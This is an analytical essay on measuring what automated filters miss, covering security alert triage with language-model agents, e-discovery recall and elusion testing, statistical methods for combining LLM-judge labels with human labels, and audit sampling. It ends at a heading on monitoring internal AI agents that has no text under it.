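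An alert is already a flag, so a company that uses a language model to sort its alerts is adding a second filter. Mistakes at this filter are hard to discover because a closed alert usually gets no further review. A cancer that radiologists miss will usually cause symptoms, but a company may never notice that someone has copied its files.

### Axelsson's base-rate argument

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied Bayes' rule to intrusion alarms. The example is a small installation with a few dozen computers, whose logs grow by a million records a day. Intruders attack twice a day and each attack leaves traces in ten records, so the base rate is 20 in a million, or 0.002%. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. One security officer, who probably has other duties, responds to the alarms.

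| Recall | False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | about 100 | 2% |

Reducing recall by almost a third barely changes how far the officer can trust an alarm, but raising the false-positive rate a hundredfold makes 98% of alarms false. One person could in principle investigate 100 alarms a day, but Axelsson expected that person to start ignoring them. He based this on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm that is wrong half the time, though nobody had run such experiments in computer security.

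Axelsson then looked at published tests of detectors. A few came close to one false alarm per 100,000 events. Others had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times as high, so between 15% and 0.15% of their alarms would be real.

Because attacks are so rare, a detector that never raised an alarm would be right about 99.998% of the events in Axelsson's example. So the fact that nearly all the alerts a system closes are harmless is not evidence that it catches attacks.

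### False alarms and benign triggers

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 security practitioners and then interviewed 21 at seven SOCs. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools often raised false positives and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts overwhelming. The title comes from an analyst who said that 99% of alerts were false positives and that the team still had to look at them all. Others gave very different figures. One survey respondent said that 50 of every 200 alerts were legitimate.

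The interviews showed that "false positive" covers two things. In a false alarm, the tool reports a security event that did not happen. In a *benign trigger*, the tool correctly detects what its makers designed it to detect, but the activity is legitimate in that organisation. For example, many companies knowingly run outdated versions of Java and get many accurate alerts about them. One customer sold furniture called a "drop table". Attackers use a database command with the same name to delete data, so every sale set off an alarm.

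Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most apparent false positives are benign triggers. A more accurate detector would not remove most benign triggers, because recognising them takes local knowledge. One team investigated large outgoing connections from a customer to another company before learning that the customer had just bought that company. The study's sample was small, though, and came mainly from European security firms whose managers had agreed to take part.

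In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured the proportion of alerts with each type of cause at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois. The NCSA has nine security operations staff, and its network sensors raise between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Two of its analysts helped the researchers sort the alerts raised from December 2020 to July 2022.

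| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attacks | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign triggers | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

The figure for benign triggers is a minimum because the researchers counted only clear cases. The unknown group could include attacks that the SOC missed.

All 1,114 alerts in the top row came from three attacks. One attack, in which an intruder took over a database server and used it to scan other machines, produced 1,101 of them. Another, in which someone used an internal account to mine Bitcoin, produced a single alert on a day with 24,921. A triage model that closed only that alert would have had a recall of 99.9% if the evaluators counted alerts, but 67% if they counted attacks.

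The sensors also missed some attacks altogether. Of 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022, four set off no relevant network alert. Account owners noticed two of these, and other people or tools found the other two. Such reports reveal attacks that the sensors missed, much as interval cancers reveal cases that screening missed, but they only cover attacks that somebody notices.

### Alert fatigue

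*Alert fatigue* is the loss of attention and accuracy that comes from working through too many alerts, most of them false. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes analysts coping by suppressing whole categories of alert, skimming by severity rating and relying too heavily on their tools' scores. Attackers can exploit the resulting blind spots.

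A well-known example is the 2013 theft of card data from the American retailer Target. A newly installed detector raised an alarm about the malware, and analysts in Bangalore passed it to colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action. Fatigue is a plausible explanation, but the case cannot prove it. Most of the evidence that fatigue makes SOC analysts less accurate is self-reported. The experiment in which radiologists missed more cancers when cancer was rare is better evidence, though of a slightly different effect.

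### When there are too many alerts to read

At one minute each, 24,000 alerts would take 400 hours to read. A nine-person team has to reduce the number it reads, and each way of doing so can miss real attacks.

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to raise the threshold at which a detector sounds an alarm. Axelsson points out that this also lowers recall. The detector then misses attacks that resemble ordinary use. At the NCSA, seven of the 11 successful attacks involved existing user accounts, and network alerts were of little use when the intruder took only a small amount of data or sent a few phishing emails.

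A team can also keep every alert but read only the top of a ranked list, though a poor ranking can be worse than none. *CT0* (2026), which describes an AI model for security work, tested rankings on 1.6 million alerts sorted into about 47,000 groups. With time to review a quarter of the groups, analysts who started with those containing the most alerts would have seen 42% of the groups linked to attacks. They would have seen 6% using the model's ranking and about 25% choosing at random. The model had only the type of alert and rough counts, so the result is weak evidence about models that can investigate. Ranking by count has a weakness too, since it would have put the NCSA's lone Bitcoin alert near the bottom.

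Merging related alerts into one case can greatly shorten the queue. Ndichu and colleagues describe DeepCASE, which groups similar sequences of events so that analysts can judge a whole group at once. In its evaluation, this reduced their workload by about 90%. Merging can also reveal an attack, because a phishing email, an odd login and a large download may each look harmless until somebody sees them together. But analysts can miss an intrusion if it is added to a group they have already judged harmless.

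Merging alerts also discards details. The NCSA's software combined repeated scans from one address into a single alert and dropped the list of machines scanned. Yang and colleagues had to recover the list from the connection logs, which raised the number of known targets from about 18,000 to 69,000. The centre keeps those logs for only two years.

Suppression rules hide patterns that the team knows to be harmless, such as its own vulnerability scans. An intruder who takes over an exempt machine inherits its exemption. The NCSA's analysts, for instance, had a list of services that may legitimately move large amounts of data, as data thieves also do. Exempting a whole type of alert is riskier than exempting one machine, because it hides everyone whose activity would trigger that alert. The lists are also hard to keep complete. The most persistent apparent attacker in the NCSA's records, active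 on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the SOC had set up without documenting it.

Automatically adding context to alerts is the safest of these measures because it does not close any alerts by itself. Software can attach a machine's owner, its purpose and the customer's working hours to an alert, which helps analysts recognise benign triggers. But analysts may dismiss a real attack if the context is out of date, for example if the records describe a machine as disconnected when it is still online. Context is also little help against stolen passwords at a place like the NCSA, where legitimate users log in from all over the world.

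### Language models as first-line analysts

Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 119 works and found little evidence from working SOCs on language models. In one field study they cite, 45 analysts sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months. More than half were requests to explain or write commands, or to draft and edit text. The analysts used GPT-4 to make sense of what they were seeing and seldom to make important decisions.

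The best data on time saved come from Microsoft's trial of its own product, reported in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). The product sorts emails that employees have reported as suspicious, closing those it classifies as harmless and leaving only the rest for analysts. In the trial, 167 professional analysts each judged 25 emails. One group worked without AI, another saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, and a third received the emails in the agent's order without knowing that the agent had ordered them.

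If analysts with the agent's verdicts read only the emails it flagged, they would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. About 83% of that gain comes from skipping the emails that the agent cleared. The figure assumes that the agent makes no mistakes. It made none in the trial, but the trial had only 93 emails, 11 of them malicious. In Microsoft's internal tests on larger samples, precision and recall were about 80%, which would reduce the gain to about fivefold. End-to-end recall would then be 70%, because the agent flags 80% of malicious emails and analysts confirm 88% of those. The control group's recall was 79%, though the difference was not statistically significant.

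Bono also tested whether analysts catch malicious emails that the agent has missed, by labelling some as harmless and attaching plausible explanations. Analysts who saw these false verdicts missed 46% of the emails, while a control group that saw no verdicts missed 17% of the same kind. Bono concludes that there is little point in showing analysts what the agent has cleared, because they will mostly agree with it. But the figures are at least as good a reason to have analysts check cleared emails without seeing the agent's verdict. Checking all of them would use up the time saved, but checking a small random sample would not.

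Language models can miss far more when they have to find the evidence themselves. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested GPT-4.1 on 1,247 alerts from a simulated four-day attack, of which 225 were related to the attack. The model searched the logs and closed or escalated each alert. It missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts, depending on which of five common methods was used to organise its work. The simplest method, with at most three searches and a single answer, did best.

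The model tended to treat an empty search as a sign that nothing was wrong, although a search can also come back empty because the model looked in the wrong place. With one method, it closed 99% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records and 30% when at least one search returned some. Having the model review its own answers made the results worse. One method of self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 right ones.

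Tsegai and colleagues then designed AIDA, a system in which one agent proposes a verdict, a second challenges it without seeing the first's private reasoning, and a third decides. Closing an alert requires stronger evidence than escalating it. AIDA missed 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

This is a large improvement, but the test was favourable to AIDA. The researchers used the same alerts that had exposed the failures guiding its design. The alerts were also easy to separate with hindsight, because two detection rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. Anyone who escalated every alert from those two rules would have missed 2.2% of the attack alerts and raised no false alarms. Nearly all the attack alerts concerned noisy early scanning, and only two the intruder gaining higher privileges.

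GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models do better on some tests. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) found that GPT-5 recognised nearly all the false positives in two public datasets. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an AI agent missed 14 of 475 real incidents but raised false alarms on 85 of 319 harmless ones.

Real threats made up 18% of the alerts in Tsegai's test and 60% of the cases in *SIR-Bench*, much higher shares than in a working SOC. AIDA wrongly escalated about 12 of 1,022 harmless alerts, or 1.2%. If it had the same error rates at the NCSA, where 0.01% of alerts came from successful attacks, fewer than 1% of AIDA's escalations would concern a successful attack. For the *SIR-Bench* agent, the figure would be about 0.04%. Both systems might also escalate many of the failed attacks, which would give the NCSA's nine staff thousands more alerts a day. Yang and colleagues knew of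 no public benchmark that modelled failed attacks and benign triggers separately, although these made up at least three quarters of the NCSA's alerts.

### Learning from analysts' decisions

Tsegai's test and *SIR-Bench* could count missed attacks because the researchers knew the right answer for every item, including the ones the model closed. A working SOC usually has only its analysts' decisions, and Ndichu and colleagues say that developers commonly train alert filters on these. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes such a system, which predicts analysts' decisions and closes alerts it expects them to consider benign. Over six months in a real SOC, it reduced the alerts shown to analysts by 61%, with a false-negative rate of 1.36%.

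Whether that rate is good depends on how often the analysts are right. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), 12 employees of one SOC judged real alarms from their workplace correctly in 83% of cases but could seldom give a correct justification. *SIR-Bench* cites operational data suggesting that second-tier analysts under time pressure catch 85% to 90% of real incidents and wrongly escalate 20% to 30% of harmless ones. Bono's unaided analysts had a precision of only 42%.

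Because analysts make mistakes, sending them more alerts can reduce the number of attacks that a SOC acts on. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) illustrates this with a calculation in which analysts are 90% accurate and the SOC acts on every unreviewed alert. When analysts review all alerts instead of 12%, the rate of false alarms acted on falls from 12.6% to 0.7%, but detection falls from 97% to 89%.

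Analysts' mistakes also become training data. Suppose that 1,000 malicious alerts reach a team and the analysts recognise 850. The other 150 enter the training data labelled as harmless. A model that misses 1.36% of the recognised attacks closes about 12 of them. If it also closes the 150, which its training makes more likely, it misses 162 in total, or 16%. An evaluation that treats the analysts' decisions as correct would still give a miss rate of 1.36%, an error known as verification bias.

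Automatic closing can make a model's error permanent. Once the model wrongly closes a certain kind of alert, analysts no longer see alerts of that kind, so nobody produces the labels that would correct the error.

The labels also reflect analysts' working circumstances. If a customer already knows its Java is outdated and does not want to be told, the analyst closes the alert, but the weakness remains. Analysts at outsourced SOCs told Alahmadi and colleagues that they escalate doubtful alerts for fear of looking incompetent or incurring fines. Other centres judge staff by how many tickets they close, which rewards hasty dismissal. A model trained on analysts' decisions at either kind of centre would probably reproduce their habits.

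If analysts read a random sample of closed alerts without seeing the model's verdict, they would provide some new labels, but this is a weak test for rare attacks. If they read 300 alerts and find no attacks, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1% on the share of closed alerts that are missed attacks. In a centre that closes 24,000 alerts a day, up to 240 of them could still be missed attacks.

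Known attacks allow a more direct measurement. Organisations already hire outside firms to test their defences, and at the NCSA these tests produced 2.7 million alerts. If a SOC let such alerts go through the ordinary queue, it could count how many attacks its model and its analysts each recognised, much as a hospital could with planted mammograms. The result would apply only to the methods the testers used. In the tests Axelsson reviewed, detectors' recall fell sharply on attacks that were new to them.

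## Legal document review and estimating what a model missed

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. A company may hold millions of emails and other files, far more than its lawyers can read, so software ranks or sorts them and the lawyers read only some. If the other side complains that documents are missing, the company has to defend its search in court, so lawyers have developed routine tests of the documents that nobody read. A relevant document here corresponds to the cancer or the attack, and the documents that the software discards correspond to the unflagged items.

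In traditional *technology-assisted review* (TAR), lawyers label some documents as relevant or not, software learns from the labels and ranks the rest, and the lawyers read from the top of the ranking. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer arrangement in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*. LinkedIn narrowed the set of documents with 25 search terms. A generative AI tool then made the final decision on each remaining document, and lawyers checked samples of its decisions.

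### Recall targets and stopping rules

Most reviews aim for a certain recall. *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litig* (2018), an order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, treats an estimated recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with a good review. The parties must also consider whether the missed documents contain anything new and important. A review that missed 30% of the relevant documents may be adequate if nearly all the missed documents were duplicates.

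Lawyers also need a rule for when to stop reading. In many reviews, the software keeps learning from the lawyers' decisions and reranking the remaining documents, so the review has no natural end. Some teams stop when they rarely see a new relevant document, but this gives no guarantee about recall. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, study rules that provide one. An expert labels a random sample before the review starts. If the sample contains 100 relevant documents and the reviewers have found 80 of them so far, estimated recall is 80%.

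Many teams check this estimate after every batch and stop as soon as it reaches the target. Lewis and colleagues show that recall then falls short on average, because the estimate fluctuates and the team stops at a moment when it is likely to be too high. In their simplest example, every document is relevant and the target is 50%. With *n* documents in the sample and *N* in the collection, the expected recall at the stopping point is

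$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{n}{n+1}\cdot\frac{N+1}{N}$$

For a large collection, that is 45.5% with a sample of 10 and 49.5% with a sample of 100. The average shortfall is small, but any single review still has about an even chance of missing its target. Courts have sanctioned parties that failed to reach the figures they promised, so lawyers may want more certainty.

To be 95% sure of reaching a given recall, a team has to overshoot it, and the fewer relevant documents in the sample, the larger the overshoot. Suppose the target is 80%. With only 14 relevant documents in the sample, the reviewers must find all 14 before they can stop, since the chance of having found all 14 at a recall of 80% is 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4%. By then their recall will average 93%. With 100 relevant documents in the sample, they can stop after finding 87, at an average recall of 86%. The last few relevant documents tend to be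 far down the ranking, so going from 86% to 93% can mean reading many irrelevant ones. Lewis and colleagues found that a larger sample, though it costs more at the start, reduced the total cost of review in almost all the scenarios they examined.

### The elusion test

After the review, lawyers can read a random sample of the discarded documents. The share of the sample that is relevant is the *elusion rate*. Multiplying it by the number of discarded documents gives an estimate of how many relevant documents the review missed.

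*Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC* (available on FindLaw), a patent dispute between two fan sellers, shows how hard the result can be to interpret. Deal Genius had searched its emails with keywords, but the test works the same way for a model. The company produced 54 documents, then read a random 2,397 of the 590,706 it had set aside and found two more that were relevant, an elusion rate of 0.08%. The set-aside pile later grew to 662,502 documents, which at the same rate would contain about 530 relevant ones, roughly ten times as many as the company had produced. The estimate is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval that ranges from about 70 to 2,000 missed documents.

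O2COOL then proposed another search, using the names of two people. It matched 28 documents, all of them relevant, and none of them had been in the random sample. Philip Favro, the special master whom the court had appointed to handle such disputes, therefore doubted the test. He wrote that the low elusion rate might be "misleading" and ordered Deal Genius to review the results of one more search. But the sample covered only about 0.4% of the pile, so even if it was properly drawn, it had roughly a 90% chance of containing none of the 28. Their absence is therefore little evidence that Deal Genius carried out the test improperly. Favro was still right to order more targeted searches, because a random sample of this size is a poor way to find rare documents.

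Some protocols set a maximum elusion rate. According to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026), a California judge's order of July 2026 in *James v. Cerebras* caps it at 3%, with a 95% confidence level for the sample. The order also requires logs of how the lawyers revised their instructions to the AI. Taken alone, a cap of this kind can be very easy to meet. If only 2% of a collection is relevant, a party could discard the whole collection unread and its elusion rate would be 2%. To judge a review, one also needs to know how many relevant documents it found. With *F* relevant documents found, *U* discarded and an elusion rate of *e*,

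$$\text{recall} = \frac{F}{F + eU}$$

This formula can still mislead when *F* comes from the lawyers' own decisions. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, warns that sampling only the discarded pile can overstate recall. Lawyers also make mistakes on the documents they read. The *Broiler Chicken* order deals with this by sampling from three piles. A made-up collection of a million documents shows how the calculation works.

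| Pile | Documents | Sample | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant in pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers marked relevant | 75,000 | 500 | 453 | 67,950 |
| Lawyers read and rejected | 50,000 | 500 | 120 | 12,000 |
| Software discarded | 875,000 | 2,000 | 46 | 20,125 |

Estimated recall is 67,950 out of 100,075, or 68%, give or take four percentage points. If the company had sampled only the discarded pile and trusted its lawyers about the rest, it would have calculated recall as 75,000/(75,000 + 20,125), or 79%. The elusion rate is 2.3%, which would satisfy a cap of 3% even though the software discarded about 20,000 relevant documents.

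The order applies the same test to reviews done entirely by people. It also requires an expert on the case to label all 3,000 sampled documents without knowing which pile each came from or what the earlier decision was, because an expert who expects a pile to contain few relevant documents may miss more of them, as radiologists did when cancer was rare. False alarms inflate the estimate of missed documents. If the expert wrongly marks one in 200 irrelevant documents as relevant, the sample from the discarded pile will contain about ten false finds, which will add some 4,300 documents to the estimate.

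None of these figures covers documents that a party removed before the review. The order treats the collection left after any keyword filtering as complete, so a recall of 75% means that the review found 75% of the relevant documents that passed the filter. In *Schulte*, the plaintiffs objected to the keyword filter for this reason. The court allowed the filter, partly because the plaintiffs had not argued that its terms were too narrow.

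Lawyers still disagree about which measure to use and who should see it. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, according to the law firm Sidley, the parties disputed in 2024 whether to validate a search by recall or by elusion. The plaintiffs wanted 98% confidence with a margin of two points, which by the usual formula requires a sample of about 3,400 documents. The defendants wanted 95% confidence with a margin of five points, which requires about 385. Berman and colleagues report that in *Schulte* the court refused to make LinkedIn disclose its elusion estimates because the plaintiffs had not pointed to a specific deficiency in what it produced. Two days later, another judge in the same district ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of the training documents that its reviewers had marked as irrelevant. If a party can see the elusion estimate only after showing that something is missing, the estimate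 does little to help it find problems it doesn't already suspect.

### When the sample contains no problems

With rarer problems, the sample will often contain none at all. The rule of three gives the limit in that case. If the true elusion rate is *e*, the chance that *n* random documents are all clean is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-e)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

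Suppose the human reviewers in the transcript example spend their 86 spare readings on random unflagged transcripts and find no problems. The upper bound on the share of unflagged transcripts with problems is then 3/86, or about 3.5%. With about 98,000 unflagged transcripts, that result is consistent with as many as 3,400 or so missed problems, although the actual number is two.

By the same formula, showing that no more than *M* problems remain among *U* unflagged items requires reading about 3*U*/*M* of them and finding no problems. Ruling out more than 100 misses among the 98,000 would take a sample of about 2,900. Ruling out more than 20 would take about 14,700, or slightly fewer after correcting for the sample being a sizeable share of the total. Even if that larger sample contained no problems, it could not show that the model's recall was good, because there could still be 20 misses,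 more than the 18 harmful transcripts the model caught.

Estimating recall directly runs into the same shortage, because only the relevant documents in a sample can be used to estimate it. JD Supra's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample* gives an example in which 123 of 383 sampled documents are relevant, and the recall estimate of 66% to 82% is based on only those 123. If 1% of documents were relevant, an auditor would have to read about 12,300 randomly chosen documents to find 123 relevant ones.

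### Combining model labels with human labels

An auditor can estimate the total number of relevant documents by combining the model's labels for the whole collection with human labels for a sample. In the made-up collection of a million documents, about 100,000 are relevant. Suppose the software has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. It flags 80,000 relevant and 45,000 irrelevant documents, or 12.5% of the collection. A lawyer, whose labels we now assume are correct, reads 1,000 documents chosen at random and gets a typical result.

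| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 80 | 20 |
| Not relevant | 45 | 855 |

The human labels alone give an estimated base rate of 100 in 1,000, or 10%. The standard error, the typical gap between the estimate and the truth, is √(0.1 × 0.9/1,000), or 0.95 percentage points. The model's million labels might reduce that error.

For the Rogan–Gladen correction, the sample gives a recall of 80/100 and a false-positive rate of 45/900, so the base rate is (12.5% − 5%)/(80% − 5%), which is again 10%. When the model has labelled a very large collection, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the two error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* derives the variance, which in this case reduces to

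$$\frac{1}{(r-f)^2}\left[\frac{(1-b)^2 f(1-f)}{m_0} + \frac{b^2 r(1-r)}{m_1}\right]$$

*m*₁ is the number of relevant documents that the human labelled, and *m*₀ is the number of irrelevant ones. With *m*₁ = 100 and *m*₀ = 900, the standard error is 1.02 points, slightly larger than it would be if we ignored the model. The correction uses the human labels only to measure the model's errors and ignores what they directly show about the base rate.

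*Prediction-powered inference* keeps that information. It takes the model's average over the whole collection and adds the average human correction in the sample. Write *M* for the model's label and *Y* for the human's, each 1 for relevant and 0 for irrelevant. Then

$$\hat b = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} M_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(Y_j - M_j)$$

$$\text{variance} \approx \frac{\text{Var}(M)}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(Y-M)}{n}$$

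The lawyer changed 20 labels from 0 to 1 and 45 from 1 to 0, so the average correction is −25/1,000, or −2.5 points. The estimate is 12.5% − 2.5% = 10%. With a million model labels, the first part of the variance is negligible. The second part uses the variance of the corrections, which is 0.064, compared with 0.09 for the human labels, so the standard error falls to 0.80 points. The method helps roughly when the human overturns fewer labels than there are relevant documents in the sample. Here, the lawyer overturned 65 labels and found 100 relevant documents.

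A refinement gives the model's labels a weight λ between 0 and 1. The estimate becomes λ times the model's average plus the average of *Y* − λ*M* in the sample. The best weight is Cov(*Y*, *M*)/Var(*M*), about 0.62 in the example, and it gives a variance of

$$\frac{(1-\rho^2)\,\text{Var}(Y)}{n}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of labels. In the example ρ² is 0.46, so the variance falls by 46% and the standard error is 0.70 points. If the model is useless, the best weight is zero and the auditor is back to the human labels alone. In a small sample, though, the auditor has to estimate the weight from few labels, which adds some error.

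The Rogan–Gladen correction has the advantage of still working when the human labels come from a set of documents with a different base rate, provided the model's false-positive and false-negative rates are the same there. Suppose the lawyer's 1,000 labels came from an earlier case in which half the documents were relevant. The human corrections would then average +7.5 points, and prediction-powered inference would estimate a base rate of 20%, twice the true rate. Rogan–Gladen would still give 10%.

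### Choosing which documents humans label

So far the lawyer has read documents at random. *Neyman allocation*, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, divides the readings between groups, or strata, to make the estimate as precise as possible. If stratum *h* contains *N*ₕ items, and labels within it have a standard deviation of *S*ₕ, the number of items to read there is proportional to

$$N_h S_h$$

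The rule assigns more readings to strata that are large or mixed, since reading ten documents from a pile where all are alike gives no more information than reading one. If items in some strata take longer to read, one divides each stratum's weight by the square root of its reading time per item.

In the example, 64% of the flagged documents are relevant, which gives a standard deviation of 0.48. Among the unflagged documents, 2.3% are relevant and the standard deviation is 0.15. But the unflagged pile is seven times as large, so the rule assigns it 685 of the 1,000 readings and the flagged pile 315. Weighting each pile by its size gives an estimate with a standard error of 0.60 percentage points.

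| Use of 1,000 human labels | Standard error (points) | Random human labels needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.95 | 1,000 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 1.02 | 860 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.80 | 1,400 |
| The same with the best weight | 0.70 | 1,860 |
| Neyman allocation | 0.60 | 2,470 |

Now suppose relevant documents are rare, at one in 1,000, and the model's error rates stay the same. The human overturns about 50 of the model's labels for every relevant document, and unweighted prediction-powered inference would need 48 times as many human labels as an estimate that ignores the model. With the best weight, the model saves about 1% of the human labels. Neyman allocation still saves about 60%, because the model's labels are too inaccurate to use directly in the estimate but still show where relevant documents are concentrated, which is enough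 to choose what the human reads.

In practice the saving is smaller, because the auditor doesn't know the standard deviations in advance. Estimating them for a pile with one relevant document in 4,700 takes more reading than most auditors can do. A sample of 685 from that pile would usually contain no relevant documents, and the estimate would then leave out everything the model missed.

The Rogan–Gladen correction also needs a more accurate model as problems get rarer. If a judge makes both kinds of error at the same rate, the analysis in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* implies that the correction beats the same number of random human labels only if that rate is below about 15% when half the items are problems. The limit falls to 7% at a base rate of 10% and to about 1% at a base rate of 1%, so for rare problems the judge's error rate has to be about as low as the base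 rate.

### How many human labels a judge saves

Recent work on LLM judges gives some idea of the savings in practice. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns the variance formula into a way of planning a study. Suppose a study would need *n** human ratings without a judge, and the judge rates *N* items. The number of human ratings needed is then

$$n = \frac{N(1-\rho^2)}{N/n^* - \rho^2}$$

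If *n** is 200 and ρ² is 0.70, 65 human ratings are enough when the judge rates 2,000 items, and 100 when it rates 400. Adding more judge ratings brings diminishing returns, because the number of human ratings cannot fall below *n**(1 − ρ²), which is 60 here. A weak judge saves few human ratings. At a ρ² of 0.1, a study that needed 100 human ratings would still need 92 with a judge rating 400 items.

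These are calculations, not experimental results, and they depend on a pilot study's estimate of ρ². If the pilot makes the judge look better than it is, the finished study will be less precise than planned. Kim also considers assigning more human ratings to item types where the judge is weak. This saves up to 12.9% of them when ρ² is 0.8 for one type and 0.1 for another, but barely 2% when the values are 0.6 and 0.3.

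Real correlations can be much lower than 0.70. In *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2026), LLMs predicted how individual people would answer survey questions. The best weight for the model's predictions was zero for 26 of 68 questions in one survey and 40 of 133 in another. With the best weights and the same number of respondents for every question, prediction-powered inference reduced the mean squared error by only 3.6% in the first survey and 1.5% in the second.

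Ye and Yoganarasimhan gained more by moving respondents between questions. They trained a second model on past surveys to predict, from a question's wording, how much uncertainty would remain after the LLM's contribution. They then assigned respondents in proportion to the square root of that uncertainty, which is Neyman's rule with a different variance. The error fell by 11.4% and 10.5% in total, equivalent to needing about a tenth fewer respondents.

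*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) describes a method that needs no past surveys. It estimates which tasks are difficult from the human labels as they arrive, and assigns the next label to the task where it is expected to reduce error most for its cost. The method needed up to 22.7% fewer labels than an even split in a simulation, but only up to 4.5% fewer on real survey data. The savings were larger in constructed cases where tasks also differed in importance and cost. Predicting one person's opinions is probably harder than recognising a relevant document, so the savings might be larger with a good document model than they were on these surveys.

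Two tests of LLM judges on AI output were also discouraging. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* had seven judges compare pairs of chatbot answers that people had already voted on. Even with the Rogan–Gladen correction, none of the judges gave a more precise result than the same number of human labels alone. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini did give a more precise result than human labels alone.

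*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* had eight models judge each other's answers to multiple-choice questions, for 56 pairings of judge and model. Under ideal conditions, using a judge reduced the number of human labels needed in six pairings on text questions and in none on questions with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet using it would have taken four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. GPT-5.5 was right about 80% of the time, so a judge that approved every answer would have been almost as accurate as Claude Sonnet 5. The best pairing, GPT-5.5 judging a much weaker model, saved about 31% of the labels. Both studies tested the Rogan–Gladen correction, and prediction-powered inference with the best weight might have saved labels in pairings where that correction did not.

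The same work found that the confidence models state in their own answers is a cheaper source of help. Stated confidence was often far too high, but answers with higher confidence were generally more accurate, so the researchers used it only to sort answers into strata. With 200 human labels divided in proportion to stratum size, the typical error in GPT-5.5's estimated accuracy was 2.46 points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. The ideal Neyman allocation, calculated from the true answers, reduced the error only to 2.41. Giving every stratum the same number of labels raised it to 4.56, because most answers were in one or two large strata.

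Another way to use a query budget is to ask the judge about the same item several times. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) allocates more queries to items where the judge's scores vary most, and reaches the same worst-case error with about half as many queries. Repeated queries make the judge's average score more stable, but they don't correct an item the judge consistently scores wrongly, and only a human label can reveal that mistake.

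### Random and targeted tax audits

Neyman allocation makes the estimate as precise as possible, but it is a poor way to find problems because reviewers spend most of their time reading documents that are almost all clean. Tax authorities face the same conflict every year. The random audits the IRS uses to estimate the tax gap take up staff time that could go to returns that look suspicious.

Suppose a tax authority's risk model performs as the document software did, so that 64% of flagged returns and 2.3% of unflagged returns contain a serious error. The authority can carry out 1,000 audits and picks returns at random within each group.

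| Audits of unflagged returns | Errors found | Standard error of the base rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 640 | no valid estimate |
| 100 | 578 | 1.32 |
| 200 | 517 | 0.95 |
| 300 | 455 | 0.79 |
| 685 | 217 | 0.60 |

Moving one audit from the flagged group to the unflagged group reduces the number of errors found by about 0.6. The first few hundred unflagged audits provide most of the precision. With 200 audits of unflagged returns and 800 of flagged ones, the estimate is as precise as it would be from 1,000 random audits, which would find only 100 errors. Increasing the unflagged audits from 300 to 685 would miss another 238 errors and reduce the standard error by only 0.19 points. Auditing some returns at random also lets the authority discover kinds of error that its model does not detect, and it leaves no taxpayer certain of escaping an audit. But about 98% of the unflagged taxpayers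 who were audited would have made no serious error.

An authority that audits its riskiest returns first loses less than the table suggests, because the audits it gives up are the least promising. But those risk-ranked audits no longer represent the flagged group, so the authority cannot combine them with the random audits in the same simple way. The risk-weighted random selection that Henderson and colleagues devised avoids this problem while giving up little revenue. But its estimates fluctuate more, so an authority that needs to detect small year-to-year changes in the tax gap still has a reason to pay for a separate random sample.

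## Monitoring of internal agents at OpenAI and Anthropic

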